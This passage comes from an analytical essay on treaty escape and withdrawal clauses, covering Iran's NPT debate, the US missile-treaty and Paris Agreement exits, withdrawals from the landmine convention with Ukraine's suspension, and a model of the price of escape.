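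A second war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli forces attacked nuclear sites again. On 28 March the lawmaker Malek Shariati announced a bill to leave the NPT. The bill would also repeal the law that implemented Iran's 2015 nuclear deal and would support cooperation with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Shariati quoted the conditions of Article X. Parliament could not pass the bill because it had not met since the war began, Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reports.

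In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* reports that 23 of the 35 members voted in favour and that Russia, China and Niger voted against. Lawmakers submitted another withdrawal bill on 20 September, as Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) also reported. They gave the bill the highest level of urgency, but parliament could not debate it without the speaker's approval.

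On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints Iran's supreme leader, called a review of NPT membership an unavoidable necessity. A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" inspectors, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

Iran was still a party to the treaty on 23 November. Its foreign ministry said the country had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). In TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, the head of parliament's security committee promised to pass a law quickly once the state had decided to leave. Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026) explains that the final decision belongs to the supreme leader. Even a law would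 not start the three-month notice period, because Iran would still have to send its notice and reasons to the other parties and the Security Council.

### The threat to withdraw as leverage

North Korea's case in 1993 suggests that a threat to leave the treaty can work. Its notice of withdrawal set a deadline, and the United States negotiated before it passed. Iran has so far threatened to leave without giving formal notice. Bunn and Rhinelander noted around 2005 that Iranian negotiators sometimes hinted at withdrawal when European governments pressed them over uranium enrichment.

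Withdrawal would end Iran's duty to admit inspectors, but it would now interrupt few inspections. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but by mid-November they had seen none of Iran's other facilities. In this respect Iran has bypassed the withdrawal clause by remaining a member while refusing much of what membership requires.

Iran also bargains separately over inspectors' access. In mid-November a deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

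Iran could lose support it needs if it leaves the treaty. Russia voted against the September referral, but the Kremlin does not want Iran to withdraw, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Withdrawing would make Iran harder to defend in the Council and could give its enemies a reason to attack again.

Iran's threat to leave the treaty has been a poor deterrent. The March bill did not prevent the referral in September, and years of earlier hints did not prevent the attacks. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council now says that Iran may leave if the attacks resume. The threat is more credible than in 2005, since Iran has suffered two wars and its clerical establishment is openly discussing withdrawal. In October a journalist asked the foreign ministry's spokesman whether the bill was a diplomatic lever. Sputnik Iran's *بقائی*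 (2026) reports that he called the debate very serious but stressed that Iran was still a member. By leaving the question open, Iran keeps whatever leverage the threat has without facing the consequences of withdrawal.

### Would the attacks meet Article X's conditions?

Iran would have a much stronger case for withdrawing than North Korea had. Attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA inspection are clearly extraordinary events, and the agency acknowledged that they had created "an unprecedented situation". They are also closely related to the treaty's subject matter, since the NPT protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy and relies on inspections to verify it. After a war whose first strikes killed its supreme leader, Iran could hardly be accused of exaggerating the danger to its supreme interests.

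Opponents could answer that the NPT does not promise protection from attack and that Israel is not a party to it. During the negotiations, Egypt argued that withdrawal should depend on a violation of the treaty or on a state supplying nuclear weapons to another. Under that standard, the attacks might not justify withdrawal. But the final text requires only an event related to the treaty's subject matter, and the 1963 clause on which it was modeled was meant to cover the actions of states outside the treaty.

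Iran's own breaches are a more serious difficulty. The IAEA's board had found it in breach the day before the first attacks, and Iran has since kept inspectors away from its uranium. Article X, unlike the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances, does not bar a state from withdrawing over events that its own breach caused. However, a government that left mainly to hide earlier violations could fail a test of good faith. Iranian lawmakers who support withdrawal say Iran's policy is still not to seek nuclear weapons, but the IAEA cannot verify this without access.

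Even a valid withdrawal would not protect Iran from the Security Council, which can act against a threat to the peace whether or not a state has broken a treaty. But Russia or China could veto any action, and both opposed even referring Iran to the Council.

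## Leaving other arms treaties: missiles and landmines

The United States left two missile treaties with Russia, in 2002 and 2019, after giving the six months' notice that each required. Unlike North Korea's, its notice was clearly long enough both times. Russia could not refuse either withdrawal, so the notice period only gave it time to respond.

### Two missile treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty both had self-judging withdrawal clauses that required a statement of reasons, much like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

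On 13 December 2001 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It cited terrorists and hostile states that were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and said some of those states were developing long-range missiles. It did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Before the withdrawal took effect, the two countries signed an agreement to reduce their deployed nuclear warheads.

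The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. On 15 June the United States broke ground on interceptor silos in Alaska. The treaty's notice period had delayed the American programme slightly and given both governments time to limit the diplomatic damage.

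The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, and later claimed that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres and that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance. It gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

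### A new threat or the other side's breach

The withdrawal clauses were self-judging, so it made no legal difference whether the United States cited a new threat or a Russian violation.

The difference matters more for what can happen during the notice period. Russia could not have removed the threat the United States cited in 2001, because that threat came from other countries and from terrorists. In 2019 Russia could have preserved the treaty by destroying the disputed missiles, so the six months served as a deadline, which Russia let pass.

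A government that alleges a breach may also claim the right to suspend its obligations before the notice period ends. The United States suspended its INF obligations on the day it gave notice, relying on the rule that allows suspension after another party's serious breach. Russia suspended its own in response. For the treaty's last six months, neither government accepted that it had to comply.

### Five withdrawals from the landmine convention

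Under Article 20 of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, often called the Ottawa Convention, a state that wants to leave must notify all the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council. The notice must include "a full explanation of the reasons", but the state doesn't have to show that extraordinary events have occurred, as it would under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The withdrawal takes effect after six months, unless the state is then at war.

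The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. No party left it until 2025, when five of Russia's neighbours gave notice of withdrawal within two months. The UN circulated the notices to the other parties in five similar documents, *Estonia* (2025), *Latvia* (2025), *Lithuania* (2025), *Finland* (2025) and *Poland* (2025).

| State | Notice | Main reasons | Effect |
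|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | Russia's war on Ukraine is an existential threat to neighbouring states, and Estonia needs the widest choice of weapons | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | Russia disregards borders, and nothing else can replace mines used together with other weapons | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | Mines slow and demoralise an invader, and Ukraine's membership did not stop Russia from mining Ukrainian land | 27 December 2025 |
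| Finland | 10 July 2025 | Finland must be ready for a long, large-scale war | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | An enemy could exploit Poland's restraint | 20 February 2026 |

All five states cited a new threat rather than a breach, since Russia had never joined the convention. Their explanations varied in detail. Lithuania described how its army would use mines alongside physical barriers, while Finland gave only three sentences. Nobody had the power to reject an explanation as incomplete.

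Critics questioned the military case for withdrawal. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* quotes Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, who said that nobody had presented data showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. A duty to give reasons would have restrained Poland more if another party could have demanded such data before the withdrawal took effect.

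The governments had decided to withdraw before they sent their notices. Estonia (2025) told the other parties that the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had recommended withdrawal on 18 March. Estonia's parliament passed the necessary law on 4 June, more than three weeks before the formal notice. Objections would have had a better chance in the spring, while parliaments were still debating, but the convention requires nothing of a government at that stage.

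The parties met in Geneva in December 2025, before any of the five withdrawals had taken effect. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) records that they noted the withdrawals "with regret" and also noted the five states' promises to respect humanitarian law. Lithuania had made the most specific promises, which were to fence and mark minefields, record their locations and begin clearing them once active fighting ended. None of the five states revoked its notice.

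The six months kept the five governments bound a little longer. *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, explains that leaving would allow planning for the return of mines to start. Campaigners quoted by Portal Obronny said that by November 2026 Finland had announced that it would buy a million mines and start production in 2028, and that Lithuania was discussing production with Poland and Ukraine.

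### The bar on leaving during a war

Article 20 of the Mine Ban Convention has a condition that the missile treaties lacked. If a state is engaged in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over. The Geneva Conventions have a similar rule. Without one, a state could drop its humanitarian duties during a conflict, when they matter most.

The test is whether the state is in an armed conflict on the last day of the six-month notice period. If Russia had attacked Estonia on 26 December 2025, one day before the Estonian withdrawal took effect, Estonia would have been barred from using antipersonnel mines until the war ended. A government that thinks it may need them therefore has to give notice at least six months before an attack whose date it cannot predict.

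Ukraine had missed that chance. It joined the convention in 2006 and reported a stockpile of 6.4 million mines that year. By 2020 it had reduced this to about 3.4 million, although it had been fighting Russian forces and Russian-backed groups since 2014. It stopped destroying the rest after the full-scale invasion of 2022 and promised to finish once it had regained its territory.

### Ukraine's case for suspension

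On 29 June 2025 President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention. A withdrawal could not take effect during the war, so the foreign ministry chose suspension, which the convention does not mention. Parliament approved it on 15 July with 299 votes. Bereziuk reports in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* that the suspension is to last until Russia's armed aggression has completely stopped.

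Ukraine notified the UN of the suspension on 18 July in a single sentence, which the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) reproduces. Ukraine invoked the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties without naming an article and declared that the suspension had begun the day before.

Ukraine set out its argument in the bill that went to parliament, relying on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on changed circumstances, which covers suspension as well as withdrawal. According to Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), the main claim was that Ukraine had relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 when it joined the landmine convention. In that memorandum, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised not to use force against Ukraine. The bill argued that this promise was an essential basis of Ukraine's consent and that Ukraine could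 not have foreseen Russia's invasion.

The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), by two lawyers in Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, adds two grounds: the military advantage Russia gained by using mines freely, and Ukraine's allegation that Russian leaders intend to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. The lawyers accept that war alone would not justify suspension, because the drafters wrote the convention for wars. They present the suspension as a way to return to the convention, since a suspended treaty remains in existence and Ukraine has said it will comply again once the threat is over.

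Ukraine's government has also relied on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. In 2026 the foreign ministry's spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, said Ukraine was acting to protect its people and not out of reciprocity, Censor.net reported. That aim explains why Ukraine wants the mines, but the right of self-defence does not by itself release a state from limits on the weapons it may use.

### The objections

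Belgium, Austria and Switzerland sent the UN formal objections to Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty on 17 October 2025, one day before the Vienna Convention's three-month period for objections ended. Norway followed on 20 October and Colombia on 4 December. Ireland objected directly to Ukraine. Switzerland condemned Russia's invasion and its use of mines, but held that the suspension had no legal effect.

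Opponents of suspending the convention first point to its text, in which the parties promised "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines, accepted a ban on reservations, and agreed that no state could withdraw while it was at war. They argue that the bar on wartime withdrawal would achieve nothing if a state could suspend the convention whenever it was attacked.

Ukraine might answer that a state with the right to withdraw from a treaty must also have the right to take the less drastic step of suspending it. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, accepts this principle in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). But he concludes that a suspension derived from the withdrawal clause must meet the same conditions as withdrawal, so it too would have to wait for the end of the war.

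Ukraine can therefore rely only on the general law of treaties to suspend the Ottawa Convention. It cannot cite a Russian breach, as the United States did when it suspended the INF Treaty in 2019, because Russia is not a party to the convention. Nor can it claim that compliance is impossible, since it can still comply, however difficult that is. The only ground left is a fundamental change of circumstances, and Kolb notes that no international tribunal has ever found that a state met the conditions of Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

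Human Rights Watch argues that Ukraine could have foreseen some armed conflict, even if not this one. Kolb's reading of the rule weakens that objection, because it excludes a change only if the parties actually foresaw it. But Article 62 also requires the change to transform the obligations radically, which seems the hardest part of the test for Ukraine to meet. The war has made it far more difficult for Ukraine to do without mines, yet the duty not to lay them in wartime is the same one it accepted in 2005.

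Human Rights Watch also reads Article 73 of the Vienna Convention as excluding an outbreak of hostilities from the rule on changed circumstances. If so, Ukraine cannot use the only article it relied on. But Article 73 leaves the effect of hostilities on treaties to other rules of international law, so it does not prove that suspension is forbidden.

Ukraine did not follow the Vienna Convention's usual procedure, because it gave the UN no reasons and declared the suspension effective before anyone could object. Kolb concludes that even if Article 62 applies, the suspension could not take effect automatically.

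### The position in 2026

At their December 2025 meeting, the parties affirmed that the convention does not allow suspension. They called on Ukraine to engage with them and invited it to continue a dialogue. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines regretted in its *Statement on Compliance* (2025) that Ukraine had not attended.

The two Ukrainian lawyers had predicted that such a meeting would change little. They wrote that it cannot rule on violations and that no court appeared to be available. They also doubted that Ukraine would treat the meeting's opinion as authoritative, because in 2016 and 2018 Ukraine had raised the problem of aggression by a non-party and received no response.

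Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), published on 24 November, reports that since the announcement Ukraine has acquired, produced and used new antipersonnel mines, some of them delivered by drone, and treats this as a violation. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* adds that some were 3D-printed. The parties will have another chance to respond when they meet from 30 November to 4 December 2026, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Twenty-Third Meeting of the States Parties*.

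### Is a bar on wartime exit a good rule?

The case for barring withdrawal during a war is that mines keep harming people after it ends. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and 84 per cent of those whose status was known were civilians. A six-month notice period alone would do little to protect civilians in a war like the one in Ukraine, now in its fifth year. A government under attack also has strong reasons to discount harm that its own people will suffer decades later.

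But the bar on withdrawal taking effect during a war gives a worried government a reason to leave early, because it can't stay in the convention and decide once a war has started. It is hard to tell how much this influenced the five states that left, because their notices did not mention it. Mines can deter an invasion only if an army has bought them and trained with them beforehand, so these governments would probably have wanted to leave in peacetime even without the bar.

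Other governments in danger have stayed in the convention or joined it. Norway also borders Russia, though only for about 200 kilometres in the far north, and Dawn reports that it stayed to preserve the stigma around mines. Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict on its own territory, and NPA's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) praised its courage. Kolb nevertheless wonders whether the bar will discourage states from joining such treaties, for fear of facing an enemy not bound by them.

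The rule's other weakness is that nobody can enforce it, so a government that believes its survival is at stake may ignore it and set its own terms, as Ukraine did. Ukraine alone decided when its suspension began and when it will end, and it accepted no new duties to the other parties in exchange.

The Ottawa Convention could have included a derogation clause for a state attacked by a country outside the convention. The clause might have required the state to report the mines it laid, mark and map the minefields, and clear them by a fixed date after the war. Lithuania has promised much of this voluntarily. The objection is that most governments at war regard themselves as the victim, so many would claim the exception, and the mines they laid under it would be just as dangerous to farmers as any others.

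On balance, the bar is justified for the use of mines, because the harm they do outlasts any emergency. It is harder to justify for production and stockpiling, which a state can reverse when the war ends. A convention that let a state under attack stockpile mines but not lay them would not have satisfied Ukraine, which wanted to use them at once. But it might have given Russia's other neighbours a reason to stay.

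## The Paris Agreement and the two United States exits

Unlike the landmine convention, which ties the right to leave to whether a state is at war, the Paris Agreement of 2015 restricts withdrawal only by time. Under the agreement, countries set and report their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The United States is the only country that has left it, and it has done so twice (Schonhardt, 2026, *So long, Paris*). Both exits were under the same clause, but the first took 41 months from announcement to effect and the second took one year.

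### Article 28

The exit clause is Article 28 of the treaty, whose text appears in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Paris Agreement* (2016). It contains three rules:

- *Lock-in.* A state may not give notice until the agreement has been in force for it for three years.
- *Delay.* The withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives the written notice, or later if the notice specifies a later date.
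- *Automatic exit.* A state that leaves the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement builds, leaves the Paris Agreement too.

A state that uses Article 28 therefore remains a party for at least four years. It does not have to show that a triggering event has occurred or explain its decision, and nobody reviews the decision. In the part of the 2019 American notice that the United Nations (2019) quoted, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo only declared the withdrawal and cited the article. He gave his reason, an "unfair economic burden" on American workers and businesses, in a press release.

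The third rule created a shortcut through the 1992 convention, which has the same lock-in and one-year delay, but whose lock-in had expired for the United States in the 1990s. If President Trump had given notice under the convention in June 2017, the United States would have been out of both treaties a year later. He didn't in his first term. The Senate had approved the convention, so leaving it was a bigger step and might have been harder to reverse.

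### The two exits by date

| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement or order | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Time from announcement to effect | About 41 months | One year and a week |
| Return | 19 February 2021 | None by November 2026 |

President Obama accepted the agreement in September 2016. It entered into force on 4 November, four days before Trump won the presidential election. When Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, the country could not give notice for another 29 months. In August his ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, wrote that the United States would give notice "as soon as it is eligible to do so", in a letter reproduced in the United Nations' *C.N.464.2017.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2017). The letter did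 not start the one-year notice period.

The United States gave formal notice on the first day the agreement allowed, and the withdrawal took effect the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost. Joe Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined thirty days later. It had been outside the agreement for 107 days, 77 of them under Trump.

Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the first day of his second term, and the UN received the notice a week later. He could give notice immediately because the three-year lock-in, which runs from the date a state joins, had already expired. Obama had joined at the end of his presidency, so almost all of the first lock-in fell within Trump's first term. Biden rejoined at the start of his presidency, so the second lock-in ended in February 2024, while he was still in office. A three-year lock-in cannot restrain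 the next president if the current one joins on the first day of a four-year term. A five-year lock-in would have prevented Trump from giving notice until February 2026.

The first lock-in shortened the American absence. If the clause had required only a year's notice, the United States could have left in June 2018 and would have been outside for about 32 months before Biden brought it back. Only parties take decisions under the agreement, and the drawback for the other members was that a government that had announced it was leaving remained a party for more than three years.

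### What bound the United States while it waited

Trump said in June 2017 that the United States was "ceasing all implementation" of what he called the nonbinding Paris accord. That description was only partly right. Until November 2020 the United States still had several legal duties:

- to maintain a national target and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it;
- to report its emissions and its progress towards the target;
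- to let experts review those reports;
- to provide climate finance to developing countries, although the agreement sets no amount for each donor.

The agreement does not oblige a country to achieve its target. The Obama administration had pledged to cut emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025, but under Article 4 a target is something a party "intends to achieve". A government that abandoned its climate policies could be accused of breaching the duty to pursue domestic measures. But the committee that promotes compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it could not impose a penalty.

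Trump's government changed its climate policies long before either exit took effect. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes how states and cities sued over the government's rollback of energy-efficiency standards and of the Clean Power Plan, Obama's programme for cutting emissions from power stations. In September 2019, two months before the formal notice of withdrawal, the government also revoked California's power to set stricter emission standards for cars. Meanwhile, a group of 25 governors said their states had adopted or strengthened 29 emission targets since June 2017.

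The United States stopped most of its work under the agreement in the year before its second withdrawal took effect in January 2026, so the withdrawal itself changed little. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), the government cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, and failed to report American emissions in 2025, in breach of the 1992 convention. It sent no delegation to the November 2025 climate summit in Brazil. CFR's *The United States Exits Paris Agreement* reports that it also eased permits for oil drilling and coal power at home and cut support for electric vehicles and wind turbines.

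The one-year delay before withdrawal kept the United States legally in the Paris Agreement but did not make it carry out its commitments. An arms treaty's notice period at least delays the deployment of a banned weapon, if the government honours the treaty until it leaves. Under the Paris Agreement, a government can drop its climate policies on the day it announces its exit, and the other parties have no remedy that would make it wait.

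### Leaving as a way to bargain

In 2017 Trump also presented the withdrawal as an opening for negotiation. He offered to re-enter on terms that were "fair to the United States", and Haley's letter left room for "suitable terms for reengagement". This approach could work in other treaties. When the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, the other members renegotiated the fees it objected to, and the United States stayed.

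Nothing similar happened with the Paris Agreement. The other governments had little to concede, because the United States had chosen its own target. If Trump found that target too expensive, he could have stayed in the agreement and announced a weaker target. Other parties would have objected, because Article 4 mentions adjusting a target only to make it more ambitious, but the agreement sets no penalty for lowering one.

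### Formal notice under the 1992 convention

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on leaving 66 international bodies and treaties, including the climate convention. At first it was unclear whether he meant a legal withdrawal. For UN bodies, the memorandum defined withdrawal as ceasing to take part in or fund them "to the extent permitted by law". Just Security noted soon afterwards that the UN had not published any notice.

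The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change on 27 February 2026. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). Until then the United States remains a party and, under the general law of treaties, could still revoke the notice. No other country has announced that it would leave.

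American lawyers disagree about whether the president could withdraw alone. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty but does not mention leaving one. The mainstream view, according to Just Security, is that a president may withdraw if international law allows it and neither the Senate nor Congress has set limits. According to *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations*, Harold Koh of Yale argued in 2018 that a president has no general power to withdraw alone. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide a similar dispute over President Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress could forbid the withdrawal by law, as it has done for NATO, but Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that this was politically unlikely.

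### How the United States could return

Rejoining the Paris Agreement alone is quick. A state becomes a party on the thirtieth day after it deposits a document accepting the agreement. Obama and Biden both deposited one without asking the Senate. Obama held that the agreement did not impose the kind of binding obligations that would require a Senate vote. According to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), both presidents also relied on the 1992 convention, which the Senate had already approved.

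After February 2027 that route will be closed until the United States rejoins the convention, because only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement. The convention has a ninety-day waiting period and the Agreement a thirty-day one. If these have to run one after the other, as the text suggests, and a president started the process on 20 January 2029, the United States would be back in the Agreement on 20 May, after an absence of almost forty months.

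Whether a president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote is disputed. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the Senate's 1992 consent survives the withdrawal, so a later president could rely on it to rejoin. Oona Hathaway of Yale also considers the case for this view very strong, and points out that the Carter administration rejoined the International Labour Organization in 1980 without asking Congress, after the Ford administration had decided to leave. The comparison is imperfect because Congress had originally authorised that membership by joint resolution, not by a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

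Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, believes a new Senate vote is necessary and sees "no way back" for the United States. The 1992 vote was unanimous, but a two-thirds majority for a climate treaty is hard to imagine today.

No court has tested Galbraith's theory. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School suggested to Inside Climate News (*As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*) that judges who treat leaving as a political question might treat rejoining the same way, which would help a president who wanted to return because the courts would let the decision stand. Congress could make rejoining harder. In January 2026, Senator John Barrasso and 23 other Republicans introduced a bill that would require a two-thirds Senate vote to join or rejoin any climate agreement, though The Washington Times (2026) expected it to have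 difficulty passing.

Galbraith probably has the better argument, but even a small chance that it fails matters to other governments, which have to decide how much to rely on American promises. The next president may also be able to leave again on a year's notice. An 18-member House delegation called for renewed cooperation at the November 2026 climate summit in Türkiye, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), but the delegation could not commit the United States to anything.

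### Did other countries follow?

No other state has left the Paris Agreement. After the United States gave notice in 2019, China and France jointly called the agreement "irreversible", and Israel's environment minister said the American decision would not lead Israel to withdraw. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) notes that Argentina was still a member in 2026 under Javier Milei, a president ideologically close to Trump. Iran, Libya and Yemen, the only other countries outside the agreement, never joined. UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) reports that 194 countries had reaffirmed the agreement at the summit in Brazil.

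Membership is a limited measure of influence, because a government that loses interest can stay in the agreement and do less. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, concedes that reluctant countries could use a long American absence as an excuse for inaction. Haskett (2025) reports in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* that researchers disagree about whether the withdrawal itself raises emissions. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the domestic policies that came with it.

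Other governments have done little to penalize countries for leaving. In February 2018 the European Commission announced that the EU would not sign trade agreements with countries that had not ratified the Paris Agreement, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, but the United States still gave notice of withdrawal.

### Did easy exit bring in more members?

Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance, which suggests a defence of Article 28. Governments could join knowing that if they regretted it, they would be bound for only about four years, and they joined quickly. To enter into force, the agreement needed 55 parties that together produced 55 per cent of global emissions, and it met that requirement and took effect less than eleven months after its adoption. Nearly every country is now a member.

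The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but never ratified it, even though it had the same exit terms as the Paris Agreement. Kyoto set binding targets for industrialised countries and none for China or India, which was the main American objection. The Paris Agreement let every country choose its own target. That difference explains American membership better than the exit clause does, and it also allowed Obama to join without Senate approval, which he had no prospect of winning.

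Easy exit may still have reassured some governments, but there is no way to tell how many would have stayed out if the lock-in had been five years instead of three. Because nobody can enforce the targets, a somewhat longer lock-in would have burdened these governments little. The other members would also have gained little from it beyond the reports and formal commitment of a government that had stopped trying to meet its target.

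## What the cases have in common, and how costly escape should be

In most of the cases, the government got what it wanted from the escape clause, at least while its crisis lasted. The clauses differed far more in what they required in return.

| Clause | Trigger | Notice | Reasons | Reviewer | Time limit | Price | Floor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT safeguard | Unforeseen import surge that seriously injures an industry | In advance if practicable | No set form | GATT members, if one complained | None fixed | Compensation or retaliation | Other trade obligations | The United States kept its 1950 hat duties until 1956 |
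| WTO safeguard | The same | At three stages | Published report | WTO panel, if a member complains | Four years, or eight with an extension | Compensation or retaliation, often after three years | Other trade obligations | The United States lost the steel case and lifted its tariffs after 21 months |
| Derogation (European Convention) | War or an emergency that threatens the life of the nation | Promptly, even if after acting | Measures and reasons | European Court of Human Rights | None fixed | None | Bans on torture and slavery, among others | Reviewers had rejected three derogations by the end of 2022 |
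| Schengen border controls | Serious threat to public policy or internal security | Four weeks ahead, or when controls begin | Necessity and proportionality | Commission, by opinion only; courts | Six months per threat until 2024, now up to three years | None | Other EU law | Germany has kept controls since 2015 despite losing in court |
| US–Argentina investment treaty | Need to protect public order or essential security | None | None until an investor sues | Arbitration tribunals | End of the need | Damages if the defence fails | Duties outside the emergency | Two tribunals largely accepted Argentina's defence and three rejected it |
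| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Extraordinary events, as the state decides | Three months | Statement of the events | None, though the Security Council receives the notice | Permanent | None in the treaty | Responsibility for earlier breaches | North Korea left in 2003, and the members never ruled on its exit |
| Missile treaties (ABM and INF) | Extraordinary events, as the state decides | Six months | Statement of the events | None | Permanent | None | Responsibility for earlier breaches | The United States left in 2002 and 2019 |
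| Landmine convention | None | Six months | Full explanation | None | Permanent | None | All duties, for a state at war when its notice ends | Five states left; Ukraine, already at war, declared a suspension |
| Paris Agreement | None | One year, after a three-year lock-in | None | None | Permanent, though a state may rejoin | None | Responsibility for earlier breaches | The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in 2026 |

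Only the two trade clauses attach an economic cost to lawful use. The United States lifted its steel tariffs early, after a ruling that exposed it to retaliation. German courts could not attach a similar consequence to their rulings on border checks, and most of the checks continued. A court can restrain a government without an economic penalty, as the House of Lords helped to do over the British detentions after 2001, but that government answered to its own judges and Parliament. The texts of the arms and climate treaties neither impose an economic cost on withdrawal nor let a reviewer refuse it.

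### A price for escape

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a model to work out how much a government should have to give up to use an escape clause. In the model, two governments trade year after year. Both gain if both keep tariffs low, but in any one year a government gains more by protecting its own industry while the other complies. The size of this extra gain depends on political pressure at home, which changes unpredictably and which the other government cannot observe.

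Without an escape clause, only the fear of losing the agreement keeps the governments in line. Suppose that a government that cheats loses its partner's cooperation for good. It will comply every year only if

max B < δ/(1 − δ) × (P − N)

B is what a country gains by cheating this year, and P and N are its average yearly payoffs with and without cooperation. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the country gives to next year compared with this year. If P − N is 10 and δ is 0.9, future cooperation is worth δ(P − N)/(1 − δ) = 90 to the country today. If political pressure can push B up to 100, the agreement will break down sooner or later.

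An escape clause also lets the government raise its tariff, pay a price *k*, and return to the agreement the next year without facing retaliation. The government complies when its gain from departing is smaller than *k* and uses the clause when the gain is larger. But *k* must stay below a ceiling, *K*, at which the government would do just as well to cheat and leave for good. The less governments care about the future, the lower that ceiling is.

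If the penalty for escape is low, governments therefore stay in the agreement but use the escape clause often, which makes the agreement stable but shallow. A penalty above *K* makes it too rigid to survive a severe shock. Two identical governments would agree on the penalty that benefits them most over time, since either might need the clause. If they differ, the one that gives in more easily to its industries will want a lower penalty.

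In this model, a government that pays openly shows that it intends to return to the agreement, which gives its partner a reason to tolerate the departure. No outside authority has to collect the payment, and an international organisation only has to report whether the government paid.

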